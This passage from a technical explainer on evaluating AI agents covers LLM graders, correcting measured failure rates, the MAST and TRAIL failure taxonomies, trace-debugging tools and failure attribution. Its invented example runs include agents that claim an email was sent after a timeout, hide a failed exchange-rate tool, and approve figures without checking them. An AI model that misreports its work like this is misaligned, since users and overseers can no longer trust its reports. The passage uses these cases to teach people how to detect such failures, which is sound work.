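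Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 real cases in which a user had criticised an answer. They used a model to filter out criticism that reflected one person's taste or circumstances, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and only later says it should be vegan. About half of the criticism remained.

| Share of answers repaired | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted answers, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
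| Corrupted answers, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

The Qwen3-8B figures for corrupted answers come from the paper's text. Its tables give 49.2% and 80.8%, which would make the gain from feedback 32 percentage points instead of 35, but both gains are substantial.

Vaguer comments helped less. On a smaller set of corrupted answers, a comment that identified the problem but not the solution raised the repair rate by about 6 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 17 for Qwen3-8B. A comment that only marked the answer as wrong, roughly equivalent to a thumbs-down, raised it by about 3 points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen. This was about a third of the benefit of a full explanation.

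### Which revision the grader preferred

Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the two revisions of each answer without seeing the comment. In many pairs either choice was reasonable, because both revisions had fixed the error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked separately at the pairs where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error.

| Source of the pair | Pairs | Chose the repaired answer | Chose the unrepaired answer | Tie |
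|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted answers, Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Corrupted answers, Qwen3-8B | 574 | 80.9% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Real conversations, Qwen3-8B | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

If ties count as errors, the grader was right on 55% to 81% of the pairs from corrupted answers and 34% to 54% of the pairs from real conversations. The set of 574 pairs seems incomplete, since Qwen3-8B's repair rates imply at least 632.

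The grader chose the original answer over its corrupted copy 97% to 99% of the time, so it could detect the errors when nothing else differed. Two revisions of the same answer also differ in wording and layout, and these differences seem to have made it miss errors. Revisions made without feedback were more likely to change the style than the content. In another test, Gemini 3 Flash revised its unrepaired answers a second time, with or without feedback. In the 123 cases where only the version with feedback fixed the error, the grader chose that version 34% of the time.

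These percentages don't measure the recall of a pass/fail grader in a live product. Such a grader sees only one answer, so it can't compare that answer with a correct version, but it also can't favor a more polished alternative.

### Errors that the grader and the agent share

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that a model grades badly on the same questions where it can't repair an answer without feedback. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash grade Qwen3-8B's pairs. It chose the repaired answer 87.7% of the time on questions where it had fixed the error both with and without feedback, and 72.2% of the time on questions where it had needed feedback to fix the error.

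Their case for keeping users involved can be set out as follows:

1. Models fail to repair some errors unless someone points them out.
2. A grader of similar ability tends to miss those errors too.
3. Users notice some of them and say so.
4. A team that replaces user feedback with a grader will therefore miss some failures that users would have reported.

The experiment directly supports the first premise, because without feedback Gemini 3 Flash failed to repair about 14% of the corrupted answers. The 15-point gap supports the second premise, but some errors may be subtle enough to be hard for any model. The grader was still right in nearly three quarters of the difficult cases.

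Other studies also find that models share errors. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) found that a grader praised a bug that also appeared in its own solutions, and suggests having a grader attempt the tasks first to find out where it is reliable. Shared errors also limit the benefit of adding graders. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was worth about two independent votes, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. Choosing models from different companies may not help much, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that their errors were about as correlated as those of models from the same company.

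A grader that is much stronger than the agent should share fewer of its errors. When Qwen3-8B graded its own pairs, it was right 67.6% of the time, compared with about 81% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a small test with a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 95.2% of the time. But a company that already runs its agent on one of the best available models can't buy a much stronger grader.

The corrupted answers can't support the premise that users notice these errors, because the model that planted each error also wrote the simulated user's comment about it and already knew where the error was. Only the real conversations can show what users notice, and that evidence is much weaker.

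Human annotators checked the judgments about whether revisions had dealt with the feedback. Kappa was 0.81 on the corrupted answers but only 0.24 on the real conversations. These judgments decide which revision should have won, so errors in them can make a grader's correct choice count as wrong. Suppose both revisions fixed the problem in 700 of the 1,000 real cases, and the judgments are wrong for 10% of revisions. About 63 of those pairs (700 × 0.9 × 0.1) would be wrongly classified as repaired only with feedback, which is nearly 30% of the 215 pairs for Gemini 3 Flash. The user could also be mistaken, and then the grader may be right to prefer the revision that didn't follow the feedback. The 34% is therefore weak evidence that the grader was usually wrong, and the 54.6% from the corrupted answers is more credible.

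The main results also come from only two revising models and one grader. The grader belongs to the same family as the stronger reviser, which could exaggerate the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that graders overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company or family.

All the tests used single answers, not agent runs. A trace can make grading easier by including evidence such as the note about the stale table, but it also gives the grader far more text in which to miss a mistake. The experiment shows that a grader can overlook errors a user might report, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with agents.

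### Failures that have no place in the rubric

A grader can also detect a failure that the developer never hears about. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. A language model graded simulated conversations on how well the agent understood the customer's intent, used the brand's voice and personalised the service. The grader could also write a note about a suspected bug.

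In one of these conversations, a customer with dairy products in the cart mentions a dairy allergy and asks the agent to confirm the order anyway. To handle this safely, the agent has to check the cart against the allergy. The rubric had no category for safety or for keeping track of the order, and the system filed the case under brand voice.

The grader wrote bug notes on 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming the order, and the grader scored all but one of those under brand voice. The notes could not affect the final check, which looked only for crashes, missing replies and a few fixed conditions. In an earlier batch of 100 conversations, the final check flagged nothing, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

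The "one in five" in the title therefore describes the final check and is weak evidence of what the model could detect. Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories and connecting the grader to the final check, but they haven't tested either change. A team whose grader seems to miss many failures should read the grader's written comments before paying for a stronger model.

### Checking a grader against human labels

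To find out how much a grader misses, people have to label a sample of runs without seeing its verdicts. The sample must include runs that the grader passed, and its failures shouldn't all come from user complaints, because failures that users don't report may be harder to detect. The developer can then calculate the grader's recall and its specificity, the share of successful runs that it correctly passes.

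A grader should get credit for catching a failure only if it flags the answer for the right reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) applies this rule to answers that cite an outdated document. Under a looser rule, a grader that flagged the answer in the revenue run for a badly labelled chart would get credit even though it missed the stale data.

The human labels will have errors too. When two people labelled 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. Zhang and colleagues report that in seven of the eight disagreements, one person had missed a real defect. If reviewers and the grader tend to miss the same failures, the grader's measured recall will be too high.

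A grader needs to be checked again when its rubric changes. In a small study, *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), agreement between the author and a grader (kappa) was 0.89 when they mainly had to decide whether each part of a question had been answered. Under later rules, they also had to judge whether the answer had overstated its source, and kappa was 0.52 with one grading model and 0.61 with another. Human reviewers also revise their criteria as they read more traces, so their earlier labels can become out of date.

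### Correcting the failure rate

The share of runs that a grader flags is usually not the share that failed. The flagged runs include the failures it caught and the successes it wrongly flagged:

flagged rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

The formula comes from medical screening, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model graders. Suppose people label 100 failed runs and 100 successful ones. The grader flags 80 of the failures and 10 of the successes, so its recall is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.90. It then flags 180 of 1,000 new runs, or 18%. The estimated true rate is

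(0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.70 = 11.4%.

The uncorrected 18% is too high because successful runs are so common that the grader's false alarms (about 89 of the 180 flags) outnumber the failures it misses (about 23). When failures are rare, the corrected estimate is also very sensitive to specificity. If the specificity were 0.88, the estimate would fall to 8.8%.

The 11.4% estimate is also imprecise, because 200 labels are too few to measure the grader's recall and specificity precisely. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 20%. If people instead labelled 200 of the new runs at random and found the same failure rate, the interval would be about 7% to 16%, without a grader. Similarly, Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, and none gave a more precise estimate than using the human labels directly.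 A grader did give a more precise estimate on an easier benchmark.

The correction is more useful when a team can reuse one set of labels for many weeks of runs. Lee and colleagues show that it still works if the failure rate changes, as long as the grader's recall and specificity stay the same. But if the grader flags nothing, as in the batch of 100 coffee orders, no correction can recover the true rate.

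### When the kind of failure changes

Recall is an average over different kinds of failure, so it changes when the mix changes. Suppose the grader catches 95% of failures caused by tool errors but only 20% of those caused by stale data. If tool errors cause 80% of failures and stale data causes the rest, the grader's overall recall is 0.80 (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20), as in the example.

A new release then fixes most of the tool errors, but the agent starts relying on old tables more often. The true failure rate rises from 11.4% to 20%, and stale data now causes 80% of the failures. Recall drops to 0.35, and the grader flags 15% of runs. A developer who still uses the old recall estimates the failure rate at (0.15 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.70, or 7.1%, so the dashboard shows a fall.

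This can happen even if users keep making the same requests. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that a new version of a system may produce different kinds of answers, which the grader judges differently. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this with two models answering the same biology questions. The denominator of the formula, the grader's recall plus specificity minus 1, was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. A value of 0 is no better than guessing. Correcting both models' scores with labels from only one can even make the worse model look better. A team that uses a grader to compare two versions of an agent therefore needs labelled runs from both.

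Reviewers can detect such a change with little effort by reading a few unflagged runs after each release. In the example, about 3% of unflagged runs were failures before the release, so a reviewer who read 50 would expect to find one or two. After the release, about 15% were failures, so the reviewer would expect to find seven or eight.

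## MAST and TRAIL: reading traces by hand and naming types of failure

Reading 50 unflagged runs after each release takes little time if the runs are as short as the revenue example, but it can take weeks if they are long. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four people with experience debugging software logs read 148 agent traces and marked every error, recording its location, type, evidence and severity. They found 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per trace.

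The traces come from agents working on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). GAIA has questions that need research, and SWE-bench has real software issues to fix.

| | GAIA | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | 117 | 31 |
| Average length | 287,000 tokens | 617,000 tokens |
| Longest trace | 7.5 million tokens | 2.1 million tokens |
| Time to label one trace | 30 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Time including checks | 110 minutes | 120 minutes |

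At 250 words a minute, reading all of an average GAIA trace would take about 14 hours, so the annotators can't have read everything. Much of the text is probably repeated, because the model's input at each step includes the earlier steps. A reviewer can safely skip the repeated text, but may also skip something important by mistake.

The annotators were paid $12.66 per trace. Machine-learning researchers then checked the labels in four rounds, which took longer than the labelling. Labelling and checking 50 traces this way would take one person more than two working weeks.

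These times don't include checking facts outside the trace. An annotator who read only the trace could catch the stale table in the revenue run, but would miss the error if the ledger itself had a wrong figure.

Reviewers changed the labels on about 62 of the 1,141 spans they checked, which Deshpande and colleagues take as evidence of high agreement. The low number of changes is weaker evidence than a kappa from two people labelling separately, because the reviewers were correcting existing labels. Most spans in TRAIL also contain no error, so there was often little to disagree about.

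### Later scores on TRAIL

Deshpande and colleagues also tested whether language models could do the annotators' job. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% for identifying both the location and type of error correctly (18% on GAIA and 5% on SWE-bench). Three of the eight models couldn't process the SWE-bench traces because the traces exceeded their context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

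Newer models have the same difficulty when given a whole trace. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, gave three 2026 models whole traces, but had to leave out 6% to 9% of the GAIA traces and 23% to 29% of the SWE-bench traces because they were too long. On the traces that fit, GPT-5.4 did no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro had a year earlier.

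The scores rose sharply when Madvil and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge each span separately, with extra checks on the whole run for problems such as repeated tool calls. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method, Sauron. One model looks up short passages of the trace and makes claims about them, and a separate check compares each claim with the passage it cites.

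| Model and method | GAIA | SWE-bench | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole trace | 15% | 1% | Reported errors that match an annotation |
| GPT-5.4, span by span | 62% | 64% | Reported errors that match an annotation |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, whole trace | 22% | 4% | Annotated errors that the model found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron | 44% | 10% | Annotated errors that the model found |

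The 64% and the 10% on SWE-bench don't conflict, because the first measure is a form of precision and the second a form of recall. If a trace has six errors and a system reports only one of them, correctly, it scores 100% on the first measure and 17% on the second. The 2025 record is clearly out of date, but these results don't show that models now find most of the errors in a long trace.

Sauron was much better at locating errors than at both locating them and naming their type. It found 73% of the annotated error locations on GAIA and 43% on SWE-bench. This is accurate enough to direct a human reviewer to suspicious steps, but a reviewer who looked only at those steps would miss many errors. A full run cost $841, or about $5.70 per trace, less than half of what the annotators received.

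Assigning each judge its own kind of error can also help, but some judges do better than others. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), three specialised judges each found more than 91% of their assigned errors in GAIA traces. Another consistently missed low-impact errors, and a fifth judge's detection rate fell from 88% on development traces to 71% on test traces.

### How MAST was built

TRAIL's annotators worked from a failure taxonomy, a fixed list of failure types with definitions. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe how they produced one such list, MAST, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* MAST is for systems in which several agents share the work, for example with one writing code and another reviewing it.

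Six experts read 150 traces from five systems without a preset list of failure types. They took notes on the failures they saw, compared new notes with earlier ones, and stopped when they found no new types in further traces. Each expert spent more than 20 hours on this, for a combined total of more than 48 minutes per trace. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines.

Three annotators tested the draft list of failure types from the notes by separately labelling the same five traces. They met to settle their disagreements and rewrote, merged or dropped types whose definitions had caused confusion. They did this three times with different traces and spent about 10 hours on the discussions. Their agreement in the final rounds averaged a kappa of 0.88.

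The finished list has 14 types in three categories. The percentages are each type's share of all labels in a larger set of traces.

| Category | Types |
|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | Acting against its own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), withholding information (0.9%) |
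| Verification | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking partly or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The 0.88 comes from very few traces, and the annotators had just spent hours agreeing on what the definitions meant. A newcomer with only the written list would probably agree with them less. The list still held up fairly well on two systems that weren't used to create it, where kappa between human annotators was 0.79.

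To label more traces, Cemri and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model the definitions and some labelled examples. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.77, compared with 0.58 without the examples. Its precision was 83% and its recall 77%, so about one label in six was wrong and the model missed nearly a quarter of the failures. They then used it to label 1,642 traces. If those rates held throughout, the model assigned about 92% as many labels as people would have (0.77 / 0.83), because the two kinds of error partly cancel out. The totals are therefore more trustworthy than the label on any single trace. A current model would very likely do better than o1, which dates from 2024.

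### A routine for a single product

A team improving one product can make its own list of failure types with far less work. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, recommend a routine that resembles the first stage of MAST. A person who knows the subject collects a varied set of traces, notes the first thing that goes wrong in each, groups similar notes, and counts the notes in each group. They stop reading when new traces no longer add or change a type.

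Annotators note only the first failure because an early error often causes the later ones. If the annotator of the revenue run also counted the wrong total, the wrong percentage and the useless check, one bad choice of table would produce four entries.

*How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) recommends a minimum of 100 traces, with a person reading at least the first 30 without help. After that, an AI agent can search the rest for similar failures, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion. Suggestions made earlier could bias the reader, who might then miss failures that take knowledge of the product to recognize.

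People also need to check the grouping. *Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader* (Bakshi, 2025) describes a session of Husain and Shankar's course in which ChatGPT proposed categories for a set of notes but left out failures to call a tool. People found the omission by sorting the notes into the proposed categories themselves.

Suppose a reviewer applies the routine to five invented runs of the company's data agent.

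| Run | Request | What happened | Note on the first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Headcount this year and last | The agent gave the right figures | None |
| 2 | Third-quarter revenue | The agent used the stale summary table | Ignored a note that the data stop on September 18 |
| 3 | Email a report to the sales team | The email tool timed out, and the agent said it had sent the report | Claimed success after a timeout |
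| 4 | Number of German customers | The agent searched for "Germany" in a column that uses "DE", found nothing, answered "none" and suggested closing the Berlin office | Took an empty result to mean zero |
| 5 | Costs in euros | The exchange-rate tool failed, and the agent used a rate from memory without saying so | Hid a tool failure |

In run 4, the reviewer doesn't blame the search, because the agent couldn't have known that the column used country codes. The advice about the office follows from the empty result, so the reviewer doesn't record it separately. The reviewer can group runs 2 and 4 as "accepted unsuitable data" and runs 3 and 5 as "concealed a tool failure".

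Run 5 adds no new type, but that is far too little evidence to stop. If a type of failure occurs in a share p of runs, the chance that n randomly chosen traces contain no example of it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a type of failure occurs in 3% of runs, a reviewer has a 40% chance of seeing no examples of it in 30 random traces and a 5% chance in 100. If it occurs in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing none in 100 traces is 37%. A reviewer can therefore stop finding new types while a rare but serious one remains undiscovered.

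Choosing varied traces instead of random ones improves the odds of finding rare types of failure, but it makes the counts of each type misleading. If the reviewer includes more runs with tool errors, concealed tool failures will look more common than they are. To estimate how often each type occurs, the team has to apply the finished list of types to a random sample of traces.

### Criteria drift

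Run 1 passed when the reviewer first read it. After seeing the stale revenue figures in run 2, the reviewer may decide that every answer should give the date of its data. Run 1 would then fail because it gives no date.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift. Nine practitioners wrote automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known people, companies and other entities from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output. Participants also reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two had required every entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most were. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

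These outputs were short enough to read at a glance. Drift may well be worse with agent traces, where a reviewer can object to the plan, the tools, the cost or the wording of the answer. Reviewers can correct for it by relabeling the early traces once the list has settled. Otherwise a count can rise simply because the reviewer became stricter.

Drift can happen even when reviewers are careful, because people discover what they want by reading the outputs. As one participant said, "it's hard to know until you see it". A rubric written before anyone has read a trace will therefore probably lack some criteria, as the coffee-ordering agent's rubric lacked one for safety.

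Even a fixed criterion can be read in different ways. Sanayei and colleagues compared Sauron's judgments with human ones on 2,586 criteria for personal-assistant runs and examined all 65 disagreements. In 62 of them, the two sides had read the criterion differently, and Sauron's reading was usually stricter than the annotators'. Clearer wording might have resolved these cases, but better evidence from the trace wouldn't have.

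### What a label leaves out

A failure label usually describes a symptom. MAST's label for partial or missing checks would fit both the email run and the German customer run, but the two runs need different fixes. In the email run, the harness could require confirmation of delivery before the agent reports success. In the customer run, the tool's description could list the country codes. A team that saw only that "did not check" occurred twice might add a general instruction to check everything, which would make runs slower and perhaps fix neither problem.

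*Error analysis to find failure modes* (2025), a practitioner's account of the routine, explicitly records only behaviour and not its causes. MAST is also meant to identify causes, which makes some of its labels hard to assign. Cemri and colleagues note that when an agent lacks information, another agent may have withheld it, the agent may have ignored it, or the system may have lost part of the conversation. Each explanation has its own label, so an annotator has to diagnose the cause before choosing one.

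Labels can still suggest which repair to try, and an experiment can then test whether it helps. Cemri and colleagues found that ChatDev, a team of coding agents, checked its programs only superficially. For example, it checked that a chess program compiled but didn't test it against the rules of chess. When they added a step that checked the program against the purpose of the task, the success rate rose by 15.6%. The set had only 30 tasks, so this was at most about five more successes.

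Types also overlap. TRAIL has one type for deviating from the task and another for doing something other than the task. Madvil and colleagues found a span where both labels were applied to the same behaviour, in which the agent skipped its search tool and answered from memory. The error was rated high impact under one label and medium under the other. The locations assigned to errors can also be inconsistent. In one trace, an agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with invalid arguments, and the annotators assigned the error to the tool's span in two steps and to the model's span in the next two. A grader that always assigned it to the model's span would be marked wrong on half of these errors, so some of the mistakes counted against graders on TRAIL may be mistakes in the labels.

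A list of failure types made from benchmark runs may also fit a live product badly. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions make up 42% of the errors in TRAIL, but Deshpande and colleagues added limits on output length to the SWE-bench agent's instructions to provoke errors. The share could be very different in an ordinary product.

Some production failures don't clearly fit any of MAST's 14 types. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gathers catalogues of failures in deployed agents, including failed scheduled jobs, exhausted budgets and simultaneous writes to the same database. The copying job that stopped on September 18 doesn't clearly fit either. An annotator would have to label what the agent did with the stale table, and the count would leave out the broken job.

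MAST also assumes that the agents work inside one shared system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep their information private. MAST has no type for some of their failures, such as never discovering that another agent could have helped, and three of its types, including repeated steps, have no counterpart among these agents' failures. Cases within MAST's intended field can also be hard to classify. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied MAST to three failed forecasts by groups of agents, and one didn't fit any type cleanly.

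A longer list, such as the 88 types in Traverse, a benchmark for finding the first mistake in a run, would reduce these gaps. But more types also give annotators more chances to disagree. For a single product, it is usually better to start with a short list based on its own traces and use a published list as a reminder of what to look for.

### Tools for reading traces

Five Microsoft developers interviewed for *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) described saving all the messages from a run to a text file and reading it afterwards. A single task could produce 50 to 100 messages or more. Researchers have built several tools to make this easier, but there is little evidence that the tools improve diagnoses.

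*XAgen* (2025) presents a tool that draws a run as a flowchart and has a language model grade each agent's output. Eight people debugged with XAgen and also with ordinary logs and a commercial monitoring tool. They rated XAgen higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction. The study didn't measure whether they found errors faster or corrected more of them. Some participants copied the grader's explanations straight into the agents' instructions, which would also copy any mistakes the grader had made.

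Other tools write the diagnosis themselves. *TraceSIR* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to shorten long entries in each trace, a second to diagnose each run, and a third to write a report on patterns across runs. The paper compares these reports with Claude Code's on 150 failed runs. Six experts, who didn't know which system had written which report, scored TraceSIR's an average of 9.7 points higher out of 100.

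The choice of model mattered more than the choice of tool. Averaged over both tools, reports written with Claude Opus 4.6 scored 22 points higher than those written with GLM-5. A language model that graded the same reports gave them an average score of 85, while the experts gave them 66. The experts judged how convincing and useful the reports were, but nobody tested whether the recommended repairs worked, so a well-written report with a wrong diagnosis could have scored well.

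AGDebugger, the tool built after the Microsoft interviews, lets a developer test a diagnosis directly by returning to an earlier message, editing it and letting the agents continue from there. In a first study, six people with experience of language models spent 15 minutes on each of two failed runs, using AGDebugger for one and a simpler version for the other. They knew the correct answers in advance. Together they described four main errors in one run and three in the other. In the run with four errors, for example, an agent had misread a table of baseball statistics, and the agent directing it had given overly vague instructions.

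If the run succeeds after the developer makes those instructions more precise, the developer has reason to work on the planning rather than on how the agent reads tables. The result can be misleading, though, because AGDebugger restores the agents only approximately. For example, it can reopen a web page at the same position but can't restore everything that was happening on the page.

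## Who&amp;When: finding the agent and step responsible

A developer who uses AGDebugger still has to choose which message to edit. Researchers call this problem failure attribution, which means identifying the agent responsible for a failed run and the step where that agent went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) defined the task for teams of agents in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* and released Who&When, a set of failed runs that many later studies have used to test their methods.

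### Two definitions of the decisive step

Let r be a run, and let Z(r) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Keep the earlier steps, replace the mistake with a correct action, and let the later steps change in response. Call the new run r′. Then

Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(r) = 1 and Z(r′) = 0; otherwise Δ(i, t) = 0.

The mistake is a decisive error if Δ(i, t) = 1, which means that correcting it turns the failed run into a success. A run can have several such errors, so Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest:

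(i\*, t\*) = the pair with Δ(i, t) = 1 and the smallest t.

Suppose a team of five agents has to report the Berlin office's travel costs in dollars. The costs were 40,000 euros, and a euro is worth 1.25 dollars, so the right answer is 50,000 dollars.

| Step | Agent | What it does | Mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for the costs in dollars | No |
| 2 | Researcher | Finds the costs in euros and the exchange rate | No |
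| 3 | Calculator | Divides by 1.25 instead of multiplying, and gets 32,000 | Yes |
| 4 | Checker | Has instructions to redo the sum, but approves 32,000 without doing so | Yes |
| 5 | Writer | Receives only the approved figure and reports it | No |

Correcting either mistake would have made the run succeed. If the calculator multiplies, the checker approves 50,000 and the writer reports it. If the calculator still divides but the checker redoes the calculation, the checker sends the figure back and the calculator corrects it. Δ is therefore 1 for both steps, and the formula selects step 3 because it comes first.

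Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different definition for their benchmark, TraceElephant. They look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable:

t\* = the smallest t such that every possible continuation after step t fails.

In the travel example, the decisive step is now step 4, and the checker is responsible. The run can still succeed after step 3, because the checker's job is to catch such mistakes, but not after step 4, because the writer never sees the amount in euros. Chen and colleagues describe a similar case, in which one agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to catch it two steps later.

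A developer would probably want both answers. Fixing the calculator removes this mistake, and a fixed checker would also catch mistakes by other agents. But a benchmark that accepts only one answer will mark a method wrong for giving the other.

Both definitions also have their own problems. Zhang and colleagues write that the actions after the corrected step are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, this would make almost any mistake decisive, since a run in which every later action is correct will usually succeed. The definition is more useful if it assumes the later agents respond as they normally would, as in the example.

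The problem with looking for the step that made failure inevitable is that many failed runs end without one. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied this in τ-bench, a simulation of airline and retail customer service where a program can check whether the correct final database state can still be reached. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained an action that made that state unreachable. In the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task was still possible. For those runs, the step where failure became final is just where the agent gave up, which doesn't help a developer find out why.

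### The logs and their labels

Who&When has logs of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. CaptainAgent, a program that assembles a team of agents for each question, built 126 of these systems, so the set is less varied than a reader might expect from the count. Each of the 126 supplied one log of 5 to 10 steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of five agents designed by hand, and have up to 130 steps. The questions come from GAIA and from AssistantBench, a set of realistic web tasks.

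Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each log, they recorded the responsible agent, the decisive step, the reason, and whether they were certain. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. They discussed those cases until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work. The labelling took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per log.

These labels are the experts' judgments about what a correction would have achieved. Zhang and colleagues don't describe repeating any of the runs to check. Their written guidelines also differ from their formula. Under the guidelines, if several agents made mistakes, an annotator chooses the agent with the most serious one, not the earliest. In the travel example, an annotator who thought approving a sum without checking it was the more serious mistake would choose step 4.

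The experts who labelled TraceElephant followed a similar procedure. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. A method's answer may therefore sometimes be reasonable even when it differs from the step labelled in such a benchmark.

### Three ways to search a log

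Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for a language model to find the decisive error. The simplest is to give the model the whole log and ask for the agent and step responsible. In the step-by-step method, the model reads the log up to step 1, then up to step 2, and so on, and stops when it judges the latest step to be a mistake. In the halving method, the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains.

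The three methods use very different numbers of tokens. For a log of 50 steps with 300 tokens each, not counting the instructions, reading the whole log once takes 15,000 tokens. Halving takes about 30,000, because the model reads 50 steps, then 25, then about 12, and so on. The step-by-step method repeats all the earlier steps in each call, so reaching step t takes 300 × t(t + 1)/2 tokens. That is 63,000 tokens if the search ends at step 20, and 382,500 if it continues to the end.

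Each method also tends to fail differently. A model that reads the whole log can trace how the agents' work fits together, but often fails to identify the exact step. The step-by-step method can stop too early, because one false alarm ends the search. If the model wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, it has a 38% chance of reaching a mistake at step 20 (0.95^19). With halving, one wrong choice permanently discards the step that contains the mistake. A 50-step log needs about six choices, and if the model makes each one correctly 80% of the time, it finds the step in 26% of logs.

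The accuracies below are for GPT-4o, averaged over the short and long logs, with and without the correct answer to the question. The token counts are for the long logs.

| Method | Tokens | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 17,106 | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 87,720 | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Halving | 34,659 | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | None | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best results, 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, come from different methods. The 14.2% is hardly better than guessing. Naagarajan and Streif calculated that always naming the first step would be right for 16% of the short logs and always naming the last would be right for 12% of the long ones, an average of 14%.

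Combining methods helped somewhat. When GPT-4o first chose the agent from the whole log and then examined only that agent's steps, it found the right step in 12.3% of the long logs, compared with 7.9% for the step-by-step method alone. The combined method used about 149,000 tokens.

The methods were more useful for estimating which agent caused the most failures. Across all the long logs, each method attributed the most failures to the web-browsing agent, as did the experts. A team could use such counts to decide which agent to work on first, even when many individual verdicts are wrong. But random guesses would also attribute most failures to an agent that takes most of the steps, so the team should compare each agent's share of the failures with its share of the steps.

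### Scores in 2026

These scores are now out of date. The table compares GPT-4o's results without the correct answer to results from 2026.

| Model and method | Short logs, agent | Short logs, step | Long logs, agent | Long logs, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole log | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, whole log | 67.2% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 22.4% |
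| Claude Opus 5, influence graph | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, direct prompt | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, direct prompt | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The whole-log and graph results for Opus 5 come from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026). One model turns the log into a graph by grouping steps into larger actions and linking two actions when the later one reused something faulty from the earlier one. A second model starts at a suspicious action and works backwards along the links, but moves the blame to an earlier action only if the original log shows that the error came from there. Over short and long logs together, this method found the right agent in 69% of cases and the right step in 47%.

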